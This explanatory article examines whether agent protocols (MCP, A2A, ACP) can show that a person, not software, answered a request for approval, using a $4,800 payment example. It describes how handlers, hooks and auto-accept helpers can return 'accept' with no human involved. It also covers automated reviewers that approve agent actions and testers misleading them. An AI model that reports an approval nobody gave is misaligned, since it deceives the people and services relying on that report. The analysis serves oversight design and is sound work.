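# How an agent protocol can know that a person answered its request for human input

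## What is a request for human input in an agent protocol?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out by calling other software. An agent protocol is a common message format for those calls. It lets an agent from one company use another company's tools, or delegate work to another company's agent, without custom code for each pairing. Most calls run unattended from start to finish, but sometimes a tool partway through its work needs something that only a person can supply. It can then pause and send an input request, a message sent back towards the user that asks for an answer before the work continues.

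The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent uses a tool or data source. In MCP, a request for input is called "elicitation". The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, standardises how one agent delegates work to another. A remote agent that needs input marks its task as "input required". The same software often uses both protocols. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) expects an agent that takes on work over A2A to call MCP servers to do it.

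### The parties, and a payment of $4,800

The user is the person the work is done for. The client is the software on the user's side that receives the input request and returns the answer. It can be a chat application or another agent. The asking service, such as an MCP server or a remote A2A agent, sends the request and relies on the answer. In larger jobs, an orchestrating agent between the client and the asking services splits the task among other agents or tools and receives their input requests.

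These names describe positions in a chain of messages, and software can fill even the position of user. A2A's list of actors defines the user as a "human or automated service" with a goal that requires an agent's help. The protocol also assigns the role "user" to every message from the client's side, whether a person or software wrote it.

Suppose a company's accounts department runs an agent, and the finance manager tells it to replace some office equipment. The accounts agent hires a purchasing agent from an outside vendor over A2A. The purchasing agent finds a supplier and calls a payments service over MCP to pay the $4,800 price. The company has never paid this supplier before, and the payments service requires a person to approve any first payment, so it stops and asks whether to release the money. The payments service is the asking service, the purchasing agent is its client, the accounts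 agent is the orchestrating agent, and the finance manager, who may be in a meeting when the request arrives, is the user.

### Why a running tool stops to ask

A tool may request human input because it needs a fact, a choice or a confirmation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the specification page on input requests, gives an example that asks for the user's GitHub username. In Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, a documentation page for Python developers, a tool that sets up databases asks the user to choose a region for one. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation*, the guide for TypeScript developers, describes a tool that deletes a dataset only if the user ticks a box labelled "Yes, delete it".

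MCP forbids servers to collect passwords, API keys or payment credentials through a form, because the client can read what the user enters. The server instead sends a web address, and the user enters the secret on a page in the browser, outside the client. The specification calls these two methods form mode and URL mode.

Who supplies the answer matters more in some of these cases than in others. A username is right or wrong no matter who enters it, and a client that copies it from a settings file saves the user some trouble. But a confirmation, such as the $4,800 question, is meant to give somebody with authority over the decision a chance to refuse. A script that answers "yes" removes that chance and leaves a record that looks the same as if a person had answered.

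It is arguable whether a bare yes or no belongs in a form. Model Context Protocol lists payment processing among the uses of URL mode. But a yes or no is neither a secret nor a credential, so the ban on sensitive data in forms does not clearly cover it, and the dataset example uses a form to confirm an irreversible action.

### One elicitation as JSON

The exchange begins when the purchasing agent calls the payment tool. The payments service does not finish the call. It returns a result of a special type, which means that it needs input first. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, that result could look like this:

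```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "release_payment": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Release $4,800 to Harrow Office Supply? You have not paid this supplier before.",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
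              "release": { "type": "boolean", "title": "Yes, release the payment" }
            },
            "required": ["release"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "(a string that only the service can read)"
  }
}
```

The `message` is the text for the person to read. The `requestedSchema` describes the format of the answer, in this case a single true-or-false field. MCP limits these forms to flat lists of text, number, true-or-false and menu fields so that any client can display them. The `requestState` lets the service resume the payment where it left off, and the client must return it unchanged.

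The client now obtains an answer and calls the same tool again, with the answer attached under the key that the service chose. Earlier versions of MCP sent the question by another route, but its contents were much the same. If the finance manager approves, the second call carries this:

```json
{
  "inputResponses": {
    "release_payment": {
      "action": "accept",
      "content": { "release": true }
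    }
  }
}
```

The `action` field has one of three values. The Model Context Protocol defines "accept" as the user's explicit approval and submission, for instance by clicking "Submit". "Decline" means that the user explicitly refused. "Cancel" means that the user dismissed the question without choosing, perhaps by closing the window or pressing Escape, and it also covers a browser that failed to load. A reply with "decline" or "cancel" normally has no `content`. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard, uses the same three actions.

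The client can return "accept" even when the user hasn't said yes. If the user submits the form with the box unticked, the client returns "accept" with `"release": false`. The dataset tool in the TypeScript guide checks for this case and deletes nothing. In URL mode, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the link. They may not have finished, or even started, the task on the page.

A more basic limit is that "accept" is a string the client writes. The TypeScript guide describes the action as a record of what the end user did, but its sample client returns "accept" with a rating of 5 and the comment "Smooth setup" without involving an end user. In the Python documentation, when the database tool asks for a region, the sample client immediately returns "accept" and "eu-west-1", and the tool sets up the database there. These examples show that a server built to the specification processes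 such an answer exactly as it would process a person's. They are not evidence that products behave this way, since both are teaching examples with a placeholder where a real product would show a form, and the Python page describes its answer as hard-coded.

The mechanism has a second use that makes an instructive comparison. A server can also request a piece of text from the client's language model, which MCP terms "sampling". In the example reply to a sampling request in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), a `model` field names the model that wrote the text. The elicitation reply printed beside it has an action and some content, and no field for who or what produced them. (A field of that kind would not settle much, since the client would fill it in too.)

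### Two places where software can answer first

The purchasing agent is the first software to receive the payments service's question, and its response depends on a handler, a function that the agent's developer writes to deal with elicitations. Cloudflare's *Agents can respond to MCP elicitation requests*, a release note for the company's agent toolkit, includes a sample handler named `forwardToUser`, to which the toolkit passes each request. The sample contains only a comment telling the developer to show the request to the user and an error that occurs until someone writes the missing code. The developer could add a form that shows the question to a person or a line that returns "accept" without asking anyone, and the payments service cannot detect which.

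A client must declare in advance that it supports elicitation, but the payments service can't tell from this whether anyone is there to read its question. In Cloudflare's toolkit, an agent makes the declaration whenever it has a handler, so the declaration shows only that some code is ready to take the question.

If the purchasing agent does not answer, it can pass the question up the chain by marking its own A2A task as "input required" and sending the accounts agent a prompt. The purchasing agent is then the asking service, and the accounts agent is its client. Here, too, a function supplies the reply. In AG2, a framework for building agents, the client calls a "human-in-the-loop" hook on the local agent and continues with whatever it returns. In the example in AG2's *Advanced*, the hook reads a line that someone types at a keyboard, but the framework needs only text, which a language model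 can write. A developer might have good reason to let it, because the accounts agent knows the budget and the order and may be able to say correctly that $4,800 is within both.

The finance manager sees the question only if both agents pass it on. She types something like "fine, go ahead" to the accounts agent, which sends a message to the purchasing agent, which turns that message into `"release": true`. Even when a person makes the decision, the payments service receives text generated by software. The JSON is identical whether the approval originated with her, the accounts agent or the purchasing agent.

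### Four tools for checking an answer

Most proposals for telling these cases apart rest on four ideas from computer security.

A hash is a short value computed from a piece of data. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing $4,800 to $48,000 in the text gives a different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can in practice construct a second text with the same hash, so a system can compare or sign the hash instead of the whole text. Anybody with the text can compute its hash, so the hash alone does not show who computed it.

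A digital signature also identifies the author. The signer has a private key, which is kept secret, and a public key, which is shared. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer's software usually hashes the data, then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient hashes the same data again and checks the signature against the public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a successful check assures the recipient that the claimed signatory signed the data and that nobody altered it afterwards. Both assurances depend on the secrecy of the private key, which the signatory is responsible for guarding under the standard. If the accounts agent can open the file that holds the finance manager's key, it can sign in her name, and its signature will pass every mathematical test that hers would.

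A signature also stays valid after its purpose has ended. Suppose she signs the words "release $4,800 to Harrow Office Supply". A client that kept a copy could reuse it next month with a second invoice for the same amount. To prevent this, the payments service puts a nonce, a number used once, in each question and accepts only a signature that covers that number, so it rejects an old approval. NIST's *Challenge-Response Protocol* describes the general form of this exchange and says only that it shows the other party possesses and controls the secret key. A simple counter meets several of the definitions in NIST's *nonce*, one of which notes that a nonce need not be unpredictable. But a client could guess a counter's next number and collect a signature before the payments service had asked anything, so a long random number is safer.

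Attestation is evidence that a device or program gives about itself. RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet standards document, divides the work among three roles. The attester produces the evidence, a verifier appraises it against a policy, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. In one of the document's examples, a bank's system might refuse to deal with another system unless it knows that system is in a good state. For the $4,800 payment, the finance manager's phone might supply a statement, signed with a key from its manufacturer, that her approval key is stored in a chip from which no software can copy it. That would address the worry about a key in an open file, but it wouldn't show who was holding the phone.

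### What the payments service has to go on

MCP already applies some of these tools to the bookmark, `requestState`. Because the bookmark passes through the client, a dishonest client could try to alter it. MCP therefore requires servers to protect it, for example with a keyed hash, wherever tampering could do more than make the request fail. The protected bookmark should also contain a short expiry time, the account the client logged in under, and a hash of the main details of the original call. The Python toolkit does this by default if the login passes through it. For questions that the toolkit manages itself, it also ties each answer to the exact wording it sent to the client.

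With all of that in place, the payments service can establish that the reply belongs to this payment and this question, arrived in time, and came through the same account as the original call. It still can't tell whether a person answered, because the purchasing agent made the original call through that account with no person at the keyboard, and it can return the bookmark with an answer of its own. The protection covers only the bookmark, which the service wrote, and not the answer, which is a word and a value that the client filled in.

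In this exchange, the payments service cannot tell from the reply whether a person answered, because the purchasing agent can produce every part of the reply alone. Any evidence that a person answered would have to include something that neither the purchasing agent nor the accounts agent could have made.

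## What do the protocols say about who answers?

MCP, A2A and two smaller protocols all let software pause and ask for input, but none of them requires any evidence beyond what the answering software could produce by itself. Their definitions also differ on who should answer. If the purchasing agent approves the $4,800 on its own, its "accept" misreports the user's decision under MCP's definitions, but A2A's definitions don't rule out an automated answer.

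### MCP's wording in three versions

Elicitation first appeared in the MCP version dated 18 June 2025. The version of 25 November 2025 tightened the rules for clients, and the version of 28 July 2026 changed how questions and answers are sent. All three follow a convention from internet standards, in which "MUST" marks an absolute requirement and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason.

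In the first version, Model Context Protocol only recommended that applications show which server is requesting input, let users review their answers, and offer clear ways to decline and cancel. The diagram of the exchange labelled the step between client and user "Human interaction". In November, the protocol made all three recommendations requirements and removed the label from the diagram. The July 2026 version kept the requirements.

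| Client's duty | June 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show which server is asking | SHOULD | MUST | MUST |
| Let the user review and change a form answer before sending it | SHOULD | MUST | MUST |
| Offer clear ways to decline and cancel | SHOULD | MUST | MUST |
| Implement "user approval controls" | SHOULD | SHOULD | SHOULD |
| Let the user decline at any time | SHOULD | SHOULD | SHOULD |

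The last two rows come from Model Context Protocol's separate list of security considerations, which does not match its stricter rules. As a result, a client must offer a way to decline, but the protocol only recommends letting the user decline at any time. The specification does not define "user approval controls".

All three versions also state that "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model". In context, this is about the interface, so a client may present its question in a window, in a chat or by voice. A developer could misread it as permission to leave the user out, but the duties that follow it depend on a user who can read the question and refuse.

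The November version also let servers suggest a default value for every type of field, where the June version had shown defaults only for true-or-false fields. Clients that support defaults should pre-fill the form with them. If the payments service set its "release" field to true by default, the finance manager would see a box already ticked. If she left it ticked, that value would have come from the payments service, so a service that needs a deliberate yes should leave the box empty.

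Under MCP, a server must not rely on a client's unverified statement of who the user is, because the client could forge it. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a message such as "I am joe@example.com", which a server should not treat as authoritative. The server should take the user's identity from the login instead. When a client returns "accept", it is also making an unverified statement, that the user approved, but MCP gives the server no comparable way to check it.

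### Multi round-trip requests

Until July 2026, a server could ask its question in the middle of a tool call. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) explains that the original call stayed active while the client responded. That suited a small server but caused trouble for a service that runs on many machines. SEP-2322, the design document for the new method in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), describes how the answer could arrive at a different machine from the one that had asked, so the machines needed shared storage to match the answer to the question. (A SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, proposes a change to MCP.) The wait was also a problem, because a user might take days or months to answer, or never answer.

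The new method, multi round-trip requests, splits the exchange into two independent calls. The $4,800 payment would go like this:

1. The purchasing agent calls the payment tool with the supplier's name and the amount.
2. The payments service finds that it needs an approval. It returns its question together with the bookmark, `requestState`. This reply ends the call, and the service can forget about it.
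3. The purchasing agent obtains an answer.
4. It calls the tool again with the same supplier and amount, a new request number, the answer and an exact copy of the bookmark.
5. The payments service checks the bookmark and reads the answer. It then pays, refuses or asks another question.

Without the version and capability data that every request carries, the call in step 4 could look like this:

```json
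{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_supplier",
    "arguments": { "supplier": "Harrow Office Supply", "amount": 4800 },
    "inputResponses": {
      "release_payment": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "release": true }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "(the same string that the service sent)"
  }
}
```

Any of the service's machines can process this call, because the message contains everything the machine needs. The designers said they wanted to lower cost and improve reliability, and the method does both without changing what an answer contains.

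A person can take part only in step 3, which happens on the client's side, where the payments service can't observe it. The July 2026 text of Model Context Protocol describes this step as gathering information "from the user or other sources". The words "or other sources" are weak evidence that software may answer an elicitation, so they do little to justify an automated approval. They are needed because the same method also carries requests for text from the client's language model and for a list of the folders that a server may use, and a user need not supply either of those.

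The stronger argument for allowing automated answers is that a person can give approval in advance by setting a rule. Suppose the finance manager had told the purchasing agent to approve every payment below $5,000. She could then say that she had approved this one. However, MCP's definition of "accept" requires explicit approval and gives clicks on buttons as examples, which suggests an act in response to the particular question. Since November 2025, MCP has also required clients to let users review an answer before it is sent, and a client that answers from a standing rule gives her no chance to do so. The specification does not expressly forbid automated answers, but on the more natural reading, an unattended client that returns "accept" breaks the review requirement and misstates what the user did.

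The payments service can't detect the breach, because the requirement applies to what happens on a screen the service can't see. It could cite the rule in a later dispute with the purchasing agent's vendor, but the rule doesn't help it decide whether to release the money now.

Model Context Protocol (2026) presented another change in the July version as a protection for users. A server may now ask a question only while it is processing a request from the client, so every elicitation traces back to something that users "(or their agent) started". This prevents unprompted questions, but if the agent started the work, the finance manager may not have known about the call that led to the question.

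### What a keyed hash proves about the bookmark

The announcement of the July version's release candidate includes a sample exchange in which a server sends the question "Delete 3 files?" The sample bookmark is text encoded in base64, which anyone can decode. It contains a step number and a list of three files, a, b and c. A malicious client could show the question to a person, get a yes, add a fourth file to the list and send the bookmark back. A server that used the list without checking it would delete all four files.

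A keyed hash prevents this. It is a hash that takes a secret key as a second ingredient, so that only someone who holds the key can compute it. Call the payments service's key *K* and the contents of its bookmark *s*. Before it sends the question, the service computes a tag:

*t* = HMAC(*K*, *s*)

HMAC is the standard way to build a keyed hash. The service sends *s* and *t* together as the bookmark. The client later returns a bookmark with contents *s′* and tag *t′*, along with an answer *a*. The service then checks whether

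HMAC(*K*, *s′*) = *t′*

If the client changes $4,800 to $48,000 in the bookmark, the check fails, because the client does not have *K* and so cannot compute a tag for the new contents. A successful check shows that the service wrote the contents and that nobody has altered them since.

This calculation does not include the answer *a*, so the check succeeds no matter who supplied *a*. Better cryptography would not help, because the service computes the tag before it asks the question, so the tag cannot depend on who answers.

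In a longer exchange, a bookmark can contain an earlier answer. In SEP-2322's example, a client asks to mark a software bug as resolved. The server asks how the bug was resolved and receives the answer "Duplicate". It then has to ask which earlier bug this one duplicates, and it puts the first answer in the bookmark to avoid storing it on the server. If the server protects the bookmark with a keyed hash, the hash covers that answer. But the server computes the hash after the answer arrives, so the hash proves only that the client sent "Duplicate" in the first round and did not change it in the second.

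A valid bookmark doesn't even show that the server asked anyone a question. An overloaded server can send a bookmark with no question attached, and the client may retry at once so that another machine can take over the work. The same keyed hash protects that bookmark, though no person is involved.

The safeguards around the bookmark have become stricter. SEP-2322 required servers to validate it because the client is "an untrusted intermediary", but only recommended encryption where tampering was a concern. The final specification replaced that recommendation with the current requirement to protect the bookmark. According to Model Context Protocol, an expiry time and a link to the original call do not stop a client from using a bookmark twice. Before the bookmark expires, the purchasing agent could resend the same approval and trigger a second $4,800 payment. To prevent that, the payments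 service must keep its own record of the bookmarks it has used.

The answer gets a much weaker check. *input_required*, in Model Context Protocol's documentation for TypeScript developers, says to treat answers as untrusted and recommends checking them against the expected format. This catches a name where the server expected a number, but it does little to verify an approval, where "true" and "false" are both valid and the only doubt is who chose between them.

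Other guides for developers also describe the answer as a person's. The Model Context Protocol's Python documentation refers to "something only the user has", and in a post from the Agentic AI Foundation, the server verifies the bookmark and then checks "the human's answers". A well-behaved client should get the answer from a person, but a developer reading this wording could easily conclude that the verification covers the answer as well as the bookmark.

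### A2A: the "user" may be software

When a remote agent marks its A2A task "input required", the client replies with a message that carries the task's identifier, and the work resumes. This state does not require the input to come from a person. The reply is an ordinary message of text or data. A2A has no counterpart to MCP's "accept" and "decline", so the remote agent has to work out from the reply's contents whether it has permission.

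A2A allows a user to be an automated service, and it gives every message from the client's side the role "user". The accounts agent must therefore use that label even if it writes "yes, release the payment" without consulting anybody. An auditor who later finds this approval in the logs may take it for the finance manager's decision, although the label only means that the message came from the client's side.

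The difference between the two protocols matters most when one job uses both. Suppose the payments service puts its MCP question to the purchasing agent, which passes it to the accounts agent over A2A. The accounts agent replies "yes" on its own initiative, as A2A permits. The purchasing agent translates that reply into an MCP "accept", which MCP defines as a user's explicit approval. The payments service then receives a report of approval that no person gave. This can happen without either agent being dishonest or faulty. The purchasing agent could avoid the error by asking the accounts agent whether a person had decided, but A2A has no standard field for the question or the reply.

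### Two protocols called ACP

Two other protocols, both abbreviated ACP, take opposite positions on who answers. One is the former Agent Communication Protocol, from the BeeAI project. The other is the Agent Client Protocol, which connects a coding agent to a developer's editor.

In BeeAI's protocol, an agent that needs input pauses with an "await". BeeAI's *Awaits*, an early draft now mainly of historical interest, defines the client as whoever deals with the agent, which may be another agent, a person at a screen or a system that connects through code. It compares the await to keeping a "human in the loop" but calls it more abstract, since the client "does not need to be human". In one of its two examples, the agent asks the client to confirm that a restaurant is acceptable, which depends on someone's taste. In the other, the agent asks the client to verify location data from the user's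 browser, which software could often do. Both examples use the same mechanism, and the client resumes the work by supplying the requested data.

The Agent Client Protocol takes its elicitation rules from MCP, including the duties to identify the asking agent, let the user review a form and offer clear ways to refuse. Its second version defines "accept" to mean "the user submitted or consented to the interaction". It also defines "decline" and "cancel" as acts of the user.

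The second version applies these definitions more carefully than MCP. A client that cannot display a form should return an error rather than "decline" or "cancel", "which report a user's choice". MCP counts a browser that failed to load as a "cancel", so an MCP server cannot distinguish a technical fault from a person closing the window. The first version, as Agent Client Protocol published it, has the same three definitions but lacks this rule about forms.

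The second version also covers agents that pass on questions from an MCP server. In both protocols, a client can declare which kinds of question it can display, but an empty declaration means "forms only" in MCP and "nothing" in the Agent Client Protocol. An agent that copied an empty declaration from the Agent Client Protocol into MCP would tell the MCP server that the editor could show forms when it could not. The second version therefore forbids agents to copy the declaration unchanged.

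These rules make a careful client's reply more informative, but they do not help against a careless or dishonest client, because the client itself writes the word "accept". The proposal behind the elicitation rules also describes clients that might store earlier answers and offer them as suggestions. A developer who picks a suggestion has made a choice, but a client could submit the stored answer without showing it to anyone, and the agent would receive the same reply.

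### Has anyone proposed a record of who answered?

The public index of proposals for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has 46 entries, the newest dated 5 October 2026, and none proposes a way to identify who answered a request. The entries on elicitation concern default values, menus, URL mode and multi round-trip requests. Another entry deprecates sampling, the request for text from the client's language model, so MCP is retiring the only kind of answer in this exchange that identifies what produced it.

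Someone may have suggested the idea without it appearing in the index, which mostly lists proposals that succeeded. Of the 46 proposals, 45 are final and the other has been through its review. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* require a proposal to have a sponsor, normally one of the project's working groups, before it enters the formal process. The maintainers close drafts that have found no sponsor after 180 days.

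In the blog post *MCP needs an approval button*, simianwords asked for a cryptographic guarantee that the server's request was shown to a human who approved it. Possible uses mentioned in the post include buying flight tickets, deleting folders and approving code changes. The post describes what the guarantee should achieve but doesn't give a technical design.

A simple version would add a field to the reply, perhaps named `answeredBy`, with the value "human" or "software". A client could send such a field today, but under the current rules a server should ignore anything in the answers that it does not recognise or need. Making the field standard would require a formal proposal, a working prototype and a test that clients handle it correctly. The test could confirm that a client fills in the field, but not that it does so truthfully. The field would still be useful between parties that trust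 each other. In the $4,800 chain, an accounts agent that filled in the field truthfully could mark its own "yes" as coming from software, and the purchasing agent could then avoid reporting it as the user's approval.

As the protocols stand, they name the answerer and describe the reply as follows:

| Protocol | Who answers | What the client must do | What the reply shows about the answerer |
|---|---|---|---|
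| Model Context Protocol, July 2026 | The user | Show which server is asking, let the user review a form answer, offer ways to decline and cancel | "Accept", "decline" or "cancel", written by the client; the login identifies an account |
| A2A | The client, on behalf of a human or an automated service | Send another message for the same task | The role "user", which every message from the client's side carries |
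| Agent Communication Protocol (BeeAI) | An agent, a human or a system | Supply the requested data | Nothing beyond the data |
| Agent Client Protocol, version 2 | The user | Identify the asking agent, let the user review a form answer, offer ways to decline and cancel | "Accept", "decline" or "cancel", written by the client |

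## How do automated agents come to answer?

Developers can have software answer input requests by using ordinary, documented features of existing products. Some of these features fill in the form, and others decline it without showing it to the user. They differ in who set them up and how much the user knows about them, but the service that sent the request can't tell either from the reply.

### Handlers that accept a form as it stands

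mcp-use is a library that developers build into their own MCP clients. Like Cloudflare's toolkit, it passes each elicitation to a handler that the developer writes. It also supplies ready-made replies for the handler to return. One of them, `acceptWithDefaults`, returns "accept" together with the default values that the server put in the form. In the sample handler that mcp-use publishes, nothing else happens to a form. A comment above the line mentions collecting the fields, but the line itself asks nobody.

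Model Context Protocol describes these default values as starting points, but `acceptWithDefaults` returns them as the final answer. In the $4,800 example, the payments service gave its "release" box no default, so the helper has no value to enter and can't approve the payment. If the service had ticked the box in advance, the helper would return `"release": true`, and the approval would in effect have come from the service.

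According to mcp-use, any tool call that needs human input fails if the client has no handler for the request. This gives developers a reason to add a one-line handler that accepts every request. It makes the calls succeed and is far less work than building a form and finding a person to fill it in.

Other libraries offer similar shortcuts. ExMCP, for the Elixir programming language, has a setting that accepts requests automatically. Tambo's *Elicitations*, a guide to a toolkit for chat interfaces, describes a built-in form with buttons to accept, decline or cancel. A developer can also install a handler that intercepts requests before the form appears. The guide's sample handler for a GitHub server returns "accept" with a field named `confirmed` set to true, without checking what was requested, so it would confirm deleting a project as well as creating one.

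### A script that answers before the dialog opens

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can act as an MCP client. It normally shows a dialog when a server sends an elicitation, but Anthropic's *Hooks reference* confirms that a hook can answer first. A hook is a script, or a call to another service, that Claude Code runs automatically when a particular event occurs. A hook for elicitations can accept the elicitation and supply the values itself, decline it, cancel it, or do nothing, in which case the dialog opens as usual.

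In Anthropic's example, an issue tracker keeps asking for a project key, and a hook script fills in "DOCS". The script first checks that the project key is the only field in the form, and it leaves any other request to the user. This check is sensible for a harmless question but would not be enough for a payment. A script that checked only for a single field named `release` would approve $48,000 as well as $4,800, because the amount is in the message, not the form. To enforce a $5,000 limit, the script would have to extract the amount from the message, which the payments service could reword at any time.

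If the purchasing agent ran on Claude Code, a hook could approve the payment by printing this:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "Elicitation",
    "action": "accept",
    "content": { "release": true }
  }
}
```

Claude Code would send the payments service only the action and the content. The outer layer, which shows that the answer came from a hook, would stay on the client.

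For a request in URL mode, a hook that returns "accept" skips the dialog, and the page never opens. The server still receives a report that the user agreed to visit the page.

A different hook runs after the user answers, and it can change the answer. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user enters "alice" and the server receives "alice@example.com". This hook also runs when the user declines. Anthropic warns developers to check for that, because a script that always returns "accept" turns a refusal into an acceptance. A bug in a script written to tidy up email addresses could therefore let the payment go through even though the finance manager clicked "Decline".

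A Claude Code hook can have a language model make the decision directly for many events. Anthropic doesn't offer that type of hook for elicitations, although a script could call a model itself.

The django-stateless-mcp guide *Elicitation forms and confirmations* already tells MCP server developers that hooks let Claude Code users answer elicitation requests automatically. It dates Claude Code's support for elicitation to March 2026.

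### A callback that replies to another agent

The same kind of code, such as the human-in-the-loop hook in AG2, can receive a remote agent's question over A2A. The sample hook waits for someone to type a reply but displays only "server asks input>", not the remote agent's question. If a developer copied it unchanged, the person at the keyboard might not know what they were approving.

AG2 also keeps the question out of the final response. This makes the response easier to read but can hide an automated answer from the user. If the accounts agent's hook approved the $4,800, the finance manager might receive a message that the equipment was on its way, with no sign that anyone had asked for permission.

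By default, AG2 waits indefinitely for the hook to return, so a job can hang all night if the hook depends on a person, but not if it returns a fixed string. Developers can set a time limit instead, but they then have to decide what should happen when it runs out.

### A policy that refuses every request unseen

Software can also answer "no" automatically. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, its coding agent Codex can show elicitation prompts when the setting `mcp_elicitations` is true, and otherwise rejects them automatically. Other kinds of prompt have similar settings, so a user can keep approving commands by hand while Codex refuses every question from a server.

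An automatic rejection is safer for the payments service than an automatic "yes" because no money moves, but the record can still be wrong. MCP defines "decline" as an explicit refusal by the user. If the rejection arrives as "decline", the payments service could record that the finance manager turned down Harrow Office Supply, even though she never saw the question. It might then stop offering to pay that supplier, and she would not know why.

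### Models that review approval requests

Coding agents also ask the user for approval, for example to run a command or contact a website. These approval prompts come from the client itself, unlike elicitations, which come from a server. In both Codex and Claude Code, a model can now answer many approval prompts in the user's place.

Codex normally runs inside a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can read and change certain files without permission. It asks for permission to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends this request to a separate reviewer agent. The reviewer reads a condensed record of the conversation and the proposed action, then approves or denies it with a reason. After a denial, Codex must find a safer method or stop and ask the user. It interrupts the work after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last fifty reviews. *Codex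 CLI v0.147.0* (2026), a third-party account of an August release, reports that the new command-line option `--approve-for-me` turns on the reviewer without changing the settings file.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. Codex found a safer way in four of the denied cases and asked the user in the other three, so people received three requests instead of 720.

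An approval rate of 99% could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless or that the reviewer was too lenient, so OpenAI also tested the reviewer on artificial cases. It denied 90.3% of those in which an agent overstepped its task, for example by weakening security settings. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such a system to provide firm guarantees.

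Claude Code's equivalent is auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August. The announcement also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%).

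These figures come from the company that sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a careless click. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of an earlier version, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode missed significantly more of the actions it should have stopped than the 17% Anthropic had reported, particularly because it did not monitor edits to files.

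Neither company describes its reviewer as filling in elicitation forms. Suppose the purchasing agent ran on Codex with Auto-review switched on. If Codex needed approval to call the payment tool, the reviewer could give it. The payments service would then send its own question about the $4,800, which the reviewer's approval of the call would not answer. A developer could automate that answer too, by writing a handler that passes the question to a model and returns the model's "yes" as an "accept".

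The test results give some support to such a design. If the payments service requires approval to catch mistakes, a model that notices more of them than a person does might serve that purpose better. But the service requires a person to approve a first payment. If that rule exists so that somebody with authority commits the company to the payment, the model's accuracy doesn't help.

### What a gateway adds

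Some companies route their MCP traffic through a gateway, a program that sits between clients and servers. Aklivity's *Elicitation* explains that the gateway Aklivity sells forwards a server's question to the client that opened the session and forwards the answer back, without interpreting or changing either. The gateway relays both forms and links this way and needs no special configuration.

Aklivity describes elicitation as a way to ask "the human on the other end of the agent". The gateway actually sends the request to the connected client, which gets the answer by whatever means its developer chose. Replies from scripts and people pass through the gateway in the same form.

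A company could keep records at a gateway. A record might show that the purchasing agent sent "accept" at 14:02 and that nobody altered the message on the way to the payments service. This would help in a dispute over what the agent sent, but it would not show who made the decision. The gateway could also alter an answer itself, so the payments service has to trust the gateway's operator as well.

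### Reasons to automate an answer

The simplest reason is testing. A developer checking that a tool resumes correctly after a question needs an answer every time the test runs, and waiting for a person would slow the test down. AI SDK is a toolkit for building AI applications, and the sample handler in its guide *MCP elicitation* returns a made-up username, email address and password, which a code comment describes as mock data. The guide makes the application's developer responsible for handling real requests properly.

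Other jobs run when nobody is there to answer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Martin Emde, whose unattended jobs include compiling daily notes from GitHub, Slack and Jira. If one of those services paused the job and requested his preferred date format, a fixed answer would be better than an unfinished job. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives a related reason for the company's own use of the reviewer: it keeps routine work moving but still stops for higher-risk actions.

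A third reason is that some requests get the same answer every time, as with the project key. A person who has typed "DOCS" fifty times adds nothing by typing it again, and a wrong key is easy to correct.

A user's own standing rule is the hardest of these to assess, because it can cover decisions that matter. A rule from the finance manager that approves every order below $5,000 would cover the $4,800 order, but she may not have had this case in mind. The payments service asked for human input because the supplier was new and someone needed to check it. Her rule mentions only the amount, so it addresses only whether the company can afford the payment. She could sign a narrower rule in advance as a mandate, but the payments service cannot check an unsigned rule inside her agent.

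### Configured, unknown and unwanted answers

A script that answers for the user can be acceptable or alarming, depending on her part in it. If she set it up, its answer follows her instructions, even if it misstates, in MCP's terms, what she did. She can inspect the rule, change it and explain it to an auditor. The main risk is that the rule applies to a case she didn't foresee.

A user may also not know that the automation exists. Claude Code's hooks can come from a plugin, a shared project's files or an administrator, as well as from the user's own settings. When a hook answers an elicitation, no dialog appears, so the user has no reason to suspect that there was a request.

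In an interactive session, Claude Code does not run hooks from settings files until the user has accepted a dialog about trusting the folder. In an unattended session, it never shows that dialog and treats the folder as trusted, so hooks that came with somebody else's project can run even though the user never agreed to trust it. An administrator can block most hooks from other sources, which would let the accounts department control what answers on its behalf. Users cannot switch off the administrator's own hooks.

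The vendor's purchasing agent creates the same problem without any hidden script. Its developer chose what its handler does, and the finance manager has no access to the code. She may reasonably assume that payment questions will come to her, while the vendor assumes that customers who hire an agent don't want interruptions. Neither has deceived the other, but the payments service requests her approval and receives an answer she had no part in.

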